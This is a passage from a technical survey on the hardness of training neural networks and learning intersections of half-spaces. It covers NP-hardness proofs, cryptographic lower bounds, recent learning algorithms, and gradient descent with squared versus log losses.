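A different choice of network can make the same data easy to fit. If the output is the XOR of the two hidden neurons, and inputs can take three values instead of two, fitting the network is also NP-complete. But the XOR is true when two linear sums have opposite signs, which means their product is negative. That product is a weighted sum of the inputs and of products of pairs of inputs. So a single neuron that also receives these products as inputs can fit any data that the XOR network can, and linear programming finds its weights. With 100 binary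 inputs, this neuron needs 5,050 inputs. The next section considers learners that can choose their classifier in this way.

### Trying every network

These hardness proofs need the number of dimensions to grow. If the dimension and the architecture are both fixed, Khalife and colleagues give an exact algorithm that runs in polynomial time in the number of points. It works as follows:

1. List every way in which a half-space can split the N points, with weights for each split.
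2. Choose one of these splits for each neuron in the first hidden layer. This fixes the code of every data point.
3. For each neuron in the later hidden layers, choose one of the logical functions that a threshold neuron can compute from its inputs.
4. Find the best output weights for these choices, and keep the network if it has the smallest error so far.
5. Repeat for all combinations of choices.

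The algorithm finds the best network because any two networks that make the same choices give each data point the same code in the last hidden layer. Khalife and colleagues use a weighted sum as the output, so step 4 is a convex minimisation problem, which has efficient algorithms. With a threshold output, we can instead try every logical function that the output neuron can compute.

For 100 points in the plane with no three on a line, the formula from the previous section gives 9,902 splits. A single neuron with the fewest errors is therefore easy to find. With three hidden neurons, there are

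9,902³ ≈ 9.7 × 10¹¹

combinations. A threshold output can compute 104 different functions of three inputs, which brings the total to about 10¹⁴ networks. A computer that checked a million of them per second would need about three years.

We can remove many duplicates. The order of the hidden neurons doesn't matter, and neither does which side of its boundary a neuron fires on, because the output neuron can reverse the sign of its weight. This leaves about 2 × 10¹² networks, or 24 days of computing.

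The count grows quickly with the size of the problem. With five first-layer neurons, as in the network for two triangles, there are already about 10²⁰ combinations of splits, before considering duplicates or later layers. With ten inputs instead of two, 100 points have up to 3.5 × 10¹³ splits, and three neurons have about 4 × 10⁴⁰ combinations. In general, if the hidden layers have w₁, w₂, … neurons, the running time is about

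N^(n·w₁) · 2^(w₁²w₂ + w₂²w₃ + …),

multiplied by a polynomial. The number of points is raised to a power that depends on both the dimension and the width of the first layer.

### Many neurons in the plane

Khalife and Basu asked whether the dependence on the width could be avoided when the dimension is fixed. Froese and Hertrich (2024) proved in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* that, even in the plane, no algorithm can run in time polynomial in both the number of points and the number of neurons unless P = NP. Their result applies to networks with one hidden layer whose output is a weighted sum that must match every label exactly.

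The proof starts from a version of 3-SAT in which each clause names three variables, and the task is to make exactly one variable in each clause true. Froese and Hertrich represent each choice by a strip of the plane. Two threshold neurons with parallel boundaries produce a strip on which their contribution to the output is 1, and it is 0 elsewhere. Groups of data points force the network to have one strip for each variable and one for each clause, and leave each strip only a few possible directions:

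- a variable's strip has two possible directions, one for true and one for false
- a clause's strip has three, one for each variable that could be the true one

Each variable in each clause adds one more data point, with label 1, where the clause's strip for that variable would cross the variable's "false" strip. If the variable is false, its strip covers the point, so the clause's strip must miss it, or the output would be 2. If the variable is true, its strip misses the point, so the clause's strip must cover it. The clause's strip covers exactly one of the clause's three points, so exactly one of the clause's variables is true.

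A formula with m clauses and v variables gives a network with 2(m + v) hidden neurons. One of Froese and Hertrich's illustrations has three clauses and five variables, so it would need 16 threshold neurons.

The proof relies on the weighted-sum output to tell 1 from 2, so it doesn't carry over directly to networks with a threshold output. For the weighted sum, the result also rules out approximation within any constant factor, because even telling zero error from positive error is hard. The result does not apply to very wide networks, since one hidden layer with N − 1 neurons can fit any labels on N points, and the weights are easy to find.

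Froese and Hertrich also left open whether an algorithm for data in the plane could have a running time that is exponential in the number of neurons but grows only as a fixed power of the number of points N, such as N³, however many neurons there are. The algorithm of Khalife and colleagues does not achieve this, because its exponent on N grows with the width of the first layer.

### The dimension and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

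Froese and Hertrich show that fitting one neuron with the fewest errors is W[1]-hard with respect to the dimension n, and so is fitting two hidden neurons with no errors. This means that if either problem had an algorithm whose running time is some function of n multiplied by a fixed power of N, then the clique problem, which asks for k vertices in a graph that are all joined to one another, would have an algorithm of the same kind, with k in place of n.

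They also proved a more precise statement. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, no algorithm for these problems runs in time f(n) · N^(o(n)) for any function f, where o(n) is anything that grows more slowly than n, such as √n. The hypothesis is that every algorithm for 3-SAT with v variables takes at least 2^(cv) steps in the worst case, for some constant c > 0.

The hypothesis is false. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in about

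2^(O(v log log v/√(log v)))

steps, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave another refutation. The lower bound of Froese and Hertrich has therefore lost its support. Their argument showed that a fast enough fitting algorithm would lead to a fast algorithm for cliques, and from there to a 3-SAT algorithm that the hypothesis ruled out. Such a 3-SAT algorithm now exists, so there is no contradiction.

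This doesn't provide a faster way to fit a neuron, because the argument shows only that a fast way to fit one would give a fast way to solve 3-SAT, not the reverse. Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the statements people derived from the hypothesis may still be true. The new algorithm also doesn't help with problems such as the travelling salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. In his December post, he writes that nobody knows how to find a clique of 300 people among Facebook's users significantly faster than by trying every group of that size.

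W[1]-hardness is a theorem and needs no hypothesis. But the Exponential Time Hypothesis implied that W[1]-hard problems have no algorithm of the kind described above, so there is now less support for believing that they have none. The NP-hardness results are unaffected, including those for one neuron with errors, two hidden neurons, and many neurons in the plane. They depend only on P ≠ NP, and the new running time for 3-SAT is still far from polynomial.

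## Can a fast algorithm learn an intersection of half-spaces?

Blum and Rivest's proof that fitting a network with two hidden neurons is NP-hard applies to a learner that must return a network of that shape. A PAC learner may return any classifier that predicts well, and for some classes this freedom makes a hard problem easy. *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* (Tiegel, 2024) mentions the example of logical formulas that are an OR of three ANDs. Finding such a formula from examples is NP-hard. But multiplying it out gives an AND of ORs with at most three terms each, and n inputs allow only on the order of n³ such ORs. A learner can list them all, discard any that are false on an accepted example, and return the AND of the rest.

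Nobody has found a polynomial-time workaround of this kind for intersections of half-spaces, even when there are only two. Learning an intersection of two half-spaces is NP-hard if the learner must return an intersection of half-spaces, even if it may use a larger constant number of them.

A threshold network with k hidden neurons and an AND at the output accepts an intersection of k half-spaces. If these intersections are hard to learn, so is every larger class that contains them, including networks with one or more hidden layers. Swapping the labels turns an intersection of half-spaces into a union, so unions are exactly as hard to learn.

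### Which half-space rejected the point?

With a single neuron, each example gives one linear inequality for the weights, and linear programming solves them all together. With an intersection of two half-spaces, an accepted point gives one inequality for each half-space, since both must contain it. A rejected point shows only that at least one half-space excludes it, and the difficulty of determining which is called the credit assignment problem.

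If we knew which of the two half-spaces excluded each rejected point, we could find the half-spaces with two linear programs. Without that information, there are 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, ways to assign 40 rejected points to the half-spaces. In the plane we can avoid trying them all by listing every way a line can split the points, but the number of splits grows exponentially with the dimension.

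### Hardness from encryption

NP-hardness proofs have not worked against learners that may return any classifier, and Tiegel cites known obstacles to such proofs. The evidence of hardness comes from cryptography. In a public-key system, anyone can encrypt a bit, but only the holder of the secret key can decrypt it. An attacker can therefore create training examples by encrypting random bits, with each ciphertext as the input and its bit as the label. An algorithm that learned the decryption rule from these examples, even with an accuracy slightly above one half, would predict the bits in new ciphertexts and break the system. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant introduced this argument.

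Klivans and Sherstov (2009), in *Cryptographic Hardness for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces*, applied it to an encryption system by Oded Regev. Decryption there multiplies the ciphertext, a whole number W, by a secret number A, and returns 0 if AW is within 1/4 of a whole number. Intersections of half-spaces come in as follows:

1. AW is a weighted sum of the binary digits of W. Dropping the whole-number part of each weight doesn't change the distance to the nearest whole number. With r digits, the resulting sum t lies between 0 and r.
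2. The ciphertexts of 1 then fall into at most r intervals, from 1/4 to 3/4, from 5/4 to 7/4, and so on.
3. For an interval from a to b, the condition (t − a)(t − b) > 0 excludes exactly that interval. All r conditions hold together only for ciphertexts of 0.
4. Each condition is quadratic in the digits of W. If the inputs also include the products of pairs of digits, each condition is a half-space.

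Adding inputs that have no effect reduces the number of half-spaces relative to the dimension, so the result covers intersections of nᶜ half-spaces in n dimensions for any constant c > 0. It also extends to networks with one hidden layer of polynomially many majority neurons.

The security of Regev's system depends on the difficulty of a lattice problem called the unique shortest vector problem. A lattice consists of all whole-number combinations of m given vectors in m dimensions. The task is to find its shortest nonzero vector, given that this vector is shorter by a known factor than every lattice vector not parallel to it. Klivans and Sherstov proved that a polynomial-time learner for intersections of nᶜ half-spaces could be used to solve this problem in polynomial time for a factor of about m^1.5.

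### Fewer half-spaces, or simpler ones

Tiegel lowered the number of half-spaces to any function that grows faster than log log n. The proof uses two distributions on a line instead of the encryption system. Each is a mixture of k narrow bell curves, the bells of one fall between those of the other, and both match the standard Gaussian (the normal distribution) in their first k moments, the averages of t, t², …, tᵏ. Each input's label determines which distribution it follows along a secret direction, and the input is Gaussian in every other direction. The accepted and rejected points therefore lie in alternating thin layers, which researchers call parallel pancakes. Quadratic conditions like those above separate the layers, but without the secret direction a learner can barely distinguish the points from Gaussian samples.

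A modified version of this construction gives the bound under a lattice assumption. Learning an intersection of k half-spaces, for k up to about √n, takes at least

n^(Ω(k/(log k + log log n)))

steps. For √n half-spaces this is 2^(Ω(√n)).

The construction also gives a bound for statistical query algorithms that doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. These algorithms use only estimates of averages over the examples, not the examples themselves, and most known learning methods can work this way. To learn an intersection of k half-spaces, they need either exponentially many queries or averages accurate to n^(−Ω(k)). Estimating averages that accurately would take about n^(Ω(k)) examples, which is still polynomial in n when k is constant.

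*Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (Vardi, 2026) proves that intersections of half-spaces can be hard to learn even when each half-space is very simple. The inputs are zeros and ones, each half-space is an OR of a few inputs, and all the half-spaces together involve only κ of the n inputs. The learner doesn't know which κ inputs matter. No polynomial-time algorithm can learn the intersection if κ grows faster than log log n · log log log n, though the intersection may include up to 2^κ half-spaces.

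The assumption concerns learning with errors (LWE). A vector s of m whole numbers is secret, and the task is to tell pairs (a, b), in which a is random and b is a·s plus a small random error, modulo some number q, from completely random pairs. Decryption in the matching encryption system needs the product of s with a vector u from the ciphertext, which involves every coordinate of u. Vardi cuts u into blocks and replaces each block with a table of its products with every possible block of the secret. The attacker can compute these tables without the key. Decryption then reads one entry from each table, at a position that depends only on s. Longer blocks mean fewer entries to read but much larger tables. The result is a function of κ unknown bits, which we can express with one half-space for each rejected pattern of those bits.

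Trying every set of κ inputs takes n^(O(κ)) steps. For κ up to order log n, and under mild conditions on how κ grows, Vardi's lower bound matches this running time up to a factor of log κ · log log n in the exponent.

| Result | Half-spaces | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Klivans and Sherstov | nᶜ, for any constant c > 0 | no polynomial-time algorithm for unique shortest vectors |
| Tiegel | more than order log log n | no quantum algorithm approximates shortest lattice vectors in 2^(o(m)) steps |
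| Vardi | up to 2^κ, on κ binary inputs | no algorithm recognises LWE pairs in 2^(o(m)) steps |

Tiegel's assumption implies Vardi's. Vardi also gives a version of the result under a weaker assumption, which rules out only algorithms that run in 2^(O(m^β)) steps for one fixed β between 1/2 and 1. With β = 2/3, this version applies once κ reaches about √(log n) · (log log n)².

### Do the lattice assumptions still stand?

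Nobody has proved these assumptions. In November 2026, Anthropic released a quantum algorithm that attacks certain structured lattices, whose extra algebraic symmetry makes encryption more efficient. The results above instead assume that problems on general, unstructured lattices are hard. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured systems, and some of its other findings strengthen the case for their security.

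The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis suggested another way to attack LWE, by writing it as a logic problem and solving that with the new algorithm. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) presents a derivation of such an attack, which ChatGPT wrote at Smart's prompting. The attack takes fewer than exponentially many steps only if the errors are confined to a very narrow range of W values, with log W much smaller than √(log m). In Vardi's assumption the errors spread over about √m values, so log W is about half of log m, which is too large. The assumptions behind all three results therefore still stand.

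### Why polynomials fail for two half-spaces

None of this rules out a fast algorithm for two half-spaces, or for any constant number. But *Beyond Multi-Index Models* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2026) confirms that nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm even for two.

The standard approach is the polynomial method. If a polynomial of degree d is positive on the accepted points and negative on the rejected ones, a single neuron that receives all products of up to d inputs can separate them, and linear programming finds its weights. This is how a single neuron could replace the XOR of two neurons, with d = 2. The running time depends on d because the number of products grows with it. With 100 inputs, there are about 5,000 products when d = 2 and about 5 × 10¹³ when d = 10.

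A polynomial that is positive exactly on an intersection of two half-spaces can require a very high degree. On the whole plane, no degree is high enough for the quadrant where x and y are both positive, for the same reason that no sigmoid network accepts a triangle exactly.

On a finite set of inputs some polynomial always works, but the degree it needs depends on how close the points come to the boundaries. If all points have length at most 1 and stay at least ρ away from both boundaries, degree of order log(1/ρ) is enough. But half-spaces with binary inputs can have exponentially large weights, so ρ can be exponentially small. Alexander Sherstov proved that for some pairs of half-spaces on {0, 1}ⁿ the degree must be of order n. For these pairs, the polynomial method needs 2^(Ω(n)) steps.

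### Guessing a direction

*Learning Functions of Halfspaces* (Alman, Patel and Servedio, 2026) gave the first algorithm that learns intersections of two half-spaces in 2^(o(n)) steps for any distribution of inputs. The algorithm addresses the credit assignment problem by looking for a part of the space where one half-space gives the same answer on nearly all inputs, so that the labels there depend on at most the other one.

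Call the half-spaces h₁ and h₂. An extra coordinate equal to 1 makes both boundaries pass through the origin, so h₁ accepts x when w₁·x > 0, for some unknown vector w₁ of length 1. The algorithm works on a large labelled sample:

1. Apply a linear transformation that spreads the points evenly over all directions, then rescale each point to length 1.
2. Draw a random vector g from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1/n in each coordinate, and hope that it points slightly towards w₁.
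3. Consider the region R₊ where g·x ≥ β and the region R₋ where g·x ≤ −β, with β = √(ln n)/n^(1/4).
4. Build two kinds of classifier. One rejects everything in R₋. The other draws n ln n examples from R₊ and uses linear programming to find a half-space that fits them. Outside its region, each classifier gives the more common label.
5. If one of these classifiers labels slightly more than half of the sample correctly, keep it. Otherwise, draw a new g.

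The first step, called a Forster transform, ensures that some points lie well away from the boundary of h₁. After the transform, the average of (w·x)² is at least 1/(2n) for every unit vector w. Since (w·x)² never exceeds 1, at least 1 in 4n points must have |w·x| ≥ 1/(2√n). If too many points lie in a lower-dimensional subspace, the algorithm works inside that subspace and gives all other points their more common label. The transform maps each half-space through the origin to another half-space through the origin, so it doesn't change the labels.

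If at least half of these well-separated points are on the accepted side of h₁ and the guess is lucky, h₁ accepts almost every point in R₊. The labels of those accepted points depend only on h₂. A sample of n ln n points will probably contain no exceptions, so linear programming recovers h₂ there to good accuracy. If instead most of the well-separated points are on the rejected side, h₁ rejects almost every point in R₋, and so does the intersection. The algorithm tests each classifier on the sample, so it doesn't have to determine which case holds or whether a guess was lucky.

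### Where the square root comes from

The number w₁·g has standard deviation 1/√n. Suppose a lucky guess makes it z standard deviations, or z/√n. For a point with w₁·x = 1/(2√n), this raises the typical value of g·x by z/(2√n) standard deviations. That is tiny, but the threshold β is far out in the tail of the bell curve, at z/10 standard deviations. In the tail, a small shift multiplies the probability of passing the threshold, here by about

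e^(z²/(20√n)).

Points that h₁ rejects get no such boost. Only about one point in n is guaranteed to be well separated, so this factor must exceed a fixed power of n for nearly all points in the region to be on the right side of h₁. This requires z² to be of order √n ln n. Alman and colleagues use z = 10n^(1/4)√(ln n) and prove that well-separated points are at least n^(7/3) times as likely to fall in R₊ as rejected ones. Therefore, at most a fraction 16/n^(4/3) of the points in R₊ are on the wrong side of h₁.

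The probability of such a guess is about e^(−z²/2), so the algorithm needs roughly e^(50√n ln n) attempts. The exponent grows more slowly than n, but with these constants the attempts alone outnumber 2ⁿ until n reaches about a million. Alman and colleagues did not try to optimise the constants.

The region also contains only about a 2^(−O(√n log n)) share of the sample, so the classifier beats guessing by only a similar amount. Boosting turns this slight advantage into high accuracy. It runs the algorithm repeatedly, giving more weight to the examples that previous classifiers got wrong, and combines the resulting classifiers. The number of rounds is polynomial in 1 over the advantage, so the total time is still 2^(√n) up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Boosting changes the distribution in every round, but the algorithm works for any distribution.

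### More than two half-spaces

To learn a function of k half-spaces, Alman and colleagues look for a region where each half-space's output is nearly constant. The target function is then nearly constant there too, however it combines the k outputs, so the algorithm is not limited to intersections. It can also learn any strictly layered threshold network, of any depth, with k neurons in its first hidden layer, because the network's output is a function of k half-spaces.

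Simply fixing the half-spaces one after another doesn't work. Suppose the first guess gives a region where h₁ is constant on all but a tiny fraction of the points. The guess for h₂ then keeps only a tiny fraction of that region, and most of the points it keeps may be the exceptions, where h₁ takes the other value.

When this happens, however, it reveals something useful. The exceptions can survive in such numbers only if many points in the first region were unusually far from the boundary of h₂. A larger distance makes the next guess for h₂ more effective, so the algorithm restarts with h₂ first. Each restart increases the distance by a factor of about log n. No distance exceeds 1, so for two half-spaces there are at most about log n/log log n restarts. With k half-spaces there may be (log n)ᵏ, and the guesses have to be luckier. The running time is

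2^(√n·(log n)^(O(k))),

multiplied by a polynomial in 1/ε, where ε is the allowed error. Once k is about log n/log log n, this is no better than exhaustive search.

### Learning with a margin

Faster algorithms exist if the inputs satisfy extra conditions. The first three rows of the table omit factors polynomial in k, 1/ε and 1/ρ, where ρ is the margin relative to the size of the inputs.

| Condition on the inputs | Target | Running time |
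|---|---|---|
| None | any function of k half-spaces | 2^(√n·(log n)^(O(k))) |
| Margin ρ | intersection of k | 2^(O(√(n log(1/ρ) log k))) |
| Margin ρ | intersection of two | n^(O(log(1/ρ))) |
| Margin ρ, factorizable | intersection of two | polynomial in n, 1/ρ and 1/ε |
| Gaussian | intersection of k | n^(O(1)) · (k/ε)^(O(k²)) |
| Logconcave | any function of k, for constant k | polynomial in n, times 2^((log(1/ε))^(O(1))) |

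A margin alone makes a single half-space easy to learn, because it limits how many corrections the perceptron rule makes. For an intersection of k half-spaces, *Tight Bounds for Learning Polyhedra with a Margin* (Patel and Vempala, 2026) gives the bound in the second row. The bound requires every rejected point to lie at least ρ beyond the boundary of some half-space.

Their algorithm also guesses, but it guesses a set of examples instead of a direction. It draws a very large number of accepted points and a small number M of rejected points, and hopes that the same half-space excludes all M of them. For one of the half-spaces, the chance of this is at least k^(−M). If it happens, that half-space classifies every drawn point correctly, and because of the margin, so does every half-space close to it. The algorithm then picks a random half-space from all those that fit the drawn points. The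 useless candidates are those that reject hardly anything, and each of the M points eliminates most of them. The best choice is

M = √(n log(2/ρ)/log k).

Fewer points would leave too many useless candidates, and more would make it too unlikely that one half-space excludes them all. With 10,000 dimensions, ten half-spaces and a margin of 0.01, the number of points M is about 152. The chance that one half-space excludes all of them may be as low as 10^(−152), which is too small to be practical but far larger than 2^(−10,000), about 10^(−3,010).

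The chosen half-space rejects a small part of the space, and most points there lie outside the intersection. Boosting combines many such weak classifiers into an accurate one. For √n half-spaces with a margin of 1 over a power of n, statistical query algorithms need 2^(√n) steps, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, so they can't do much better than this method.

Continuous distributions usually have no margin, because some points fall arbitrarily close to a boundary. Patel and Vempala therefore also allow a small share η of the points to lie outside the region but within ρ of it. Their algorithm then returns an intersection of half-spaces with error at most η + ε. An earlier lower bound for margin learners that must return an intersection relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis and is no longer supported.

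For two half-spaces, the polynomial method gives the running time in the third row of the table, which is faster unless the margin is almost exponentially small. *Learning Intersections of Two Margin Halfspaces under Factorizable Distributions* (Diakonikolas, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives a polynomial-time algorithm under one more condition, that the distribution is factorizable. The two weight vectors span a plane V, and the label depends only on the part of the input that lies in V. The distribution is factorizable if this part is independent of the part perpendicular to V. Neither part has to follow any particular distribution.

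The main task is to find a direction close to V. If the accepted and rejected points differ noticeably in their first three moments, gradient descent on the difference finds one. If they don't, the third moments of the points within V must be far from zero, and a spectral method detects this. The algorithm then cuts the space into thin slices perpendicular to the direction found. Within a slice, the label depends almost entirely on one remaining coordinate of V, and the accepted points form an interval. A quadratic function can separate an interval from the rest, so linear programming and boosting can complete the classifier. Methods that measure only how the labels correlate with functions chosen in advance are slower, needing n^(Ω(log(1/ρ))) steps even for factorizable distributions.

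### Gaussian and logconcave inputs

When the inputs are Gaussian, even the number of half-spaces matters much less. An intersection of k half-spaces depends only on the k directions of their weight vectors, and a learner can find those directions from simple averages over the accepted points. In a direction that doesn't affect the label, the accepted points have mean 0 and variance 1, the same as the inputs overall. If the target is x₁ > 0, the accepted points have a mean of about 0.8 in the first coordinate. If it is the strip −1 < x₁ < 1, the mean is 0 but the variance falls to about 0.29.

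The algorithm computes the mean and the matrix of second moments, keeps the few directions that stand out, and searches for the best intersection within them. The search time is exponential in a power of k but grows only as a fixed power of the number of dimensions.

*Beyond Multi-Index Models* extends this to intersections of k regions with quadratic boundaries, such as balls and ellipsoids, in time

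n^(O(k)) · 2^(O((log(1/ε))³)),

where the constant in the second exponent depends on k. Such a target may depend on every direction at once. For a shell between two spheres, the label depends on the distance from the centre, which no smaller set of coordinates determines. Statistical query algorithms need n^(Ω(k)) for this problem, so the exponent of n must grow with k, unlike for flat boundaries.

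Logconcave distributions, whose densities have a concave logarithm, are a broader family that includes Gaussians and the uniform distribution on any convex body. *Robust Learning of Multi-Index Models under Logconcave Distributions via Weak Partial Learners* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, 2026) gives the bound in the last row of the table. The algorithm also tolerates wrong labels. For any constant c > 0, its error is at most (1 + c) times the smallest possible error, plus ε.

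Full agnostic learning, which allows no such factor, takes longer even with Gaussian inputs. Tikhonov and Vasilyan (2026), in *Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals*, gave an algorithm that returns a function of k half-spaces with error within ε of the best one. It takes

n^(O(k² log(1/ε)/ε²)) + (k/ε)^(O(k³/ε^2.5))

steps. Before this, the only known method that returned a classifier of this form, for two or more half-spaces, was an exhaustive search exponential in n. The dependence on ε in the exponent of n is probably unavoidable, because statistical query algorithms need n^(Ω(1/ε²)) steps to learn even a single half-space from noisy labels.

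## How does the sigmoid make gradient training possible?

Many of the algorithms in the previous section rely on linear programming, but in practice people usually train neural networks by gradient descent. The gradient is the list of the error's derivatives with respect to all the weights and biases. Each step multiplies the gradient by a small number, called the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights and biases, which lowers the error if the step is small enough. This works for sigmoid networks but not for threshold networks, where the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

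### The flat error of a threshold network

We can measure a threshold network's error by counting the labelled examples it gets wrong. As in the count of labellings for the VC dimension, each example defines a hyperplane in the space of a first-layer neuron's weights, and the neuron's output for that example changes only when the weights cross that hyperplane. A later neuron receives one of finitely many codes, and each code defines a hyperplane in the space of that neuron's weights. If a change in the weights crosses none of these hyperplanes, every neuron's output on every example stays the same, and so does the error.

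The error is therefore constant on each piece of the weight space and jumps only at the hyperplanes, which have zero volume. With ten examples, the error takes at most 11 values. If the network outputs a weighted sum, the output weights have a useful gradient, but the hidden weights still don't.

Suppose a threshold neuron on the number line fires when x − t > 0, and it should accept the point x = 2. With t = 4 it rejects the point. Lowering t to 3.9 brings it closer to a correct value, but the neuron still rejects the point, so it still makes one mistake. The same change raises a sigmoid neuron's output s(x − t) from 0.119 to 0.130, so its error falls slightly, and the derivative of the error shows which way to move t.

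### The gradient through a hidden layer

Consider a network with one hidden layer of sigmoid neurons of steepness λ and a sigmoid output. For an input x with label y, which is 0 or 1, the network computes

zⱼ = wⱼ·x + bⱼ, hⱼ = s(λzⱼ), F = v₁h₁ + … + vₘhₘ + c, p = s(F),

and its error is E = (p − y)²/2. The chain rule gives the derivatives, starting from the output and working backwards:

1. The derivative of E with respect to F is δ = (p − y)p(1 − p), because s′ = s(1 − s).
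2. The derivative with respect to the output weight vⱼ is δhⱼ, and with respect to the output bias c it is δ.
3. The derivative with respect to the hidden sum zⱼ is δⱼ = δ · vⱼ · λs′(λzⱼ).
4. The derivatives with respect to the hidden weights wⱼ are δⱼx, and with respect to the bias bⱼ it is δⱼ.

The gradient for a whole training set is the sum of the gradients for the individual examples. In a deeper network, step 3 repeats for each earlier layer, adding up the contributions to each neuron from all the neurons it feeds. This method is called backpropagation, and Rumelhart and colleagues adopted the sigmoid for it.

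For example, the XOR network from the first section has hidden sums x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 and x₁ + x₂ − 1.5, and output sum h₁ − h₂ − 0.5. It correctly accepts (1, 0) with thresholds, but with sigmoids and λ = 1, the hidden sums of 0.5 and −0.5 give outputs of 0.622 and 0.378, so F = −0.255 and p = 0.437. Since p is below 1/2, the sigmoid network wrongly rejects the point.

The label is 1, so δ = −0.563 · 0.246 = −0.139. Both hidden neurons have slope 0.235, which gives δ₁ = −0.033 and δ₂ = 0.033. Gradient descent therefore raises the first hidden neuron's sum at this input and lowers the second's. One step with learning rate 1 on all the weights and biases raises p from 0.437 to 0.497.

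### Steeper neurons learn more slowly

A steep sigmoid is a better copy of the step, but the factor λs′(λz) in step 3 then becomes tiny for most inputs. For a neuron whose sum is z = 0.5:

| Steepness λ | Difference from the step's output | Slope λs′(λz) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.378 | 0.235 |
| 3 | 0.182 | 0.447 |
| 10 | 0.0067 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

For a given z, the slope increases with λ until λ is about 1.54/|z|, or 3.1 in this case, and then falls almost exponentially. With λ = 50, this example has practically no effect on the neuron's weights.

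The slope at the boundary is λ/4, so it grows with λ. As λ increases, the gradient becomes concentrated in a thinner strip around the boundary. The slope exceeds 0.01 where |z| is below 4.6 for λ = 1, below 0.69 for λ = 10 and below 0.17 for λ = 50. As λ tends to infinity, the strip disappears and the gradient becomes zero almost everywhere, as for the threshold neuron.

Gradient descent can make a neuron steeper by increasing its weights. Starting with small weights keeps the slopes large enough for training early on. Depth also shrinks the derivative, because each sigmoid layer multiplies it by another slope of at most 1/4 when λ = 1. If no weight is larger than 1 in absolute value, the derivative along a single path through five hidden layers shrinks by a factor of at least 4⁵ = 1,024.

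### Local minima with the squared loss

A loss is a function that turns an output and a label into an error. With the squared loss, even a single sigmoid neuron can be hard to train. If its sum is −10 on an example with label 1, its output is badly wrong, but the factor p(1 − p) makes the derivative only about −0.000045. Auer, Herbster and Warmuth call such flat regions "saturation" in *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons* and show that they can also create local minima, where every small change in the weights increases the error although much better weights exist elsewhere.

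One of their illustrations is a neuron with a single weight w, no bias, and two examples. The desired output is 0.55 for the input 10 and 0.25 for the input 0.7. Without the factor 1/2, the squared error is

(s(10w) − 0.55)² + (s(0.7w) − 0.25)².

The best weight is about 0.013, with an error of 0.064. Another minimum is near w = −1.57, where the neuron matches the second example almost perfectly. There, the first example's sum is −15.7, deep in the flat part of the sigmoid, so its error of about 0.30 hardly changes with w. Between the two minima, the error rises to 0.32. Gradient descent with small steps from w = −1 therefore ends at the worse minimum.

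Fractional targets like these also arise from yes-or-no labels. If an input occurs 20 times, 11 times with label 1 and 9 times with label 0, its average squared error is (p − 0.55)² plus a constant. So a noisy data set can have the same local minima.

Auer and colleagues extend the construction by adding inputs of very different sizes. Each new example has its own minimum at weights where all the earlier examples are in flat regions. In d dimensions, they place n/d examples along each axis. The error is then a sum of d separate functions, one for each weight, and any combination of their minima is a minimum of the whole. This gives

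(n/d)ᵈ

local minima when n is a multiple of d. Ten examples in two dimensions can have 25, and 100 examples in ten dimensions can have ten billion. If the neuron has a bias, the guaranteed number is (n/2d)ᵈ, rounding n/2d down, which is still 9,765,625 in the ten-dimensional case.

These examples are artificial, and no weights fit them exactly. When some weights do fit every example exactly, the error never decreases along a straight line away from those weights, so gradient descent can't get trapped in a worse minimum. It can still be very slow in the flat regions.

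### The log loss and matching losses

A different loss removes the bad minima for every data set. The log loss is −ln p if the label is 1 and −ln(1 − p) if it is 0. In terms of the neuron's sum z, these are ln(1 + e^(−z)) and ln(1 + e^z). In both cases, the derivative with respect to z is simply

p − y.

For the badly wrong neuron with z = −10 and label 1, the derivative is −0.99995 instead of −0.000045. The second derivative is p(1 − p), which is always positive, so the loss is a convex function of the weights. The sum of the loss over any set of examples is also convex, so every local minimum is a global one.

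If a hyperplane separates the two classes, the log loss has no minimum at finite weights. Scaling up the weights of any neuron that separates them brings the loss closer to zero but never to zero, so the neuron keeps getting steeper as training continues.

The log loss is an example of a matching loss. Suppose the neuron's output is φ(z) for some differentiable, increasing function φ. The matching loss for a desired output y is

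∫ (φ(t) − y) dt, from t = φ⁻¹(y) to t = w·x,

where φ⁻¹(y) is the sum at which the output would be right. (For the sigmoid with a label of 0 or 1, the lower limit is infinite.) Helmbold, Kivinen and Warmuth, in *Worst-case Loss Bounds for Single Neurons*, describe it as an area between the curve φ and the horizontal line at height y. Its gradient is (φ(w·x) − y)x, and its second derivative in any direction u is φ′(w·x)(u·x)², which is never negative. The matching loss is therefore convex for every such φ. For the sigmoid it is the log loss, up to a term that depends only on the label, and for a neuron that outputs its sum unchanged it is the squared loss.

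No neuron with a bounded output has the squared loss as its matching loss. Helmbold and colleagues used matching losses to bound the total loss of gradient descent. Their bound grows with the neuron's maximum slope. *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) uses matching losses to learn half-spaces from partly corrupted examples with random binary inputs.

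A matching loss also removes the steepness problem for a single neuron. If the output is s(λz), the matching loss is the log loss divided by λ, and its gradient is (p − y)x, without the factor λs′(λz). As λ grows, p approaches the threshold neuron's output of 0 or 1. A gradient step with learning rate 1 then becomes

w − (p − y)x,

which is the perceptron rule, here with labels of 0 and 1. The loss itself approaches |z| for a mislabelled point and 0 for a correctly labelled one. Unlike the number of mistakes, it changes as the boundary moves towards a mislabelled point.

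### Why convexity fails for networks

In a network, the matching loss removes only the output neuron's slope from the gradient. The hidden neurons' slopes remain, and the error is generally no longer convex.

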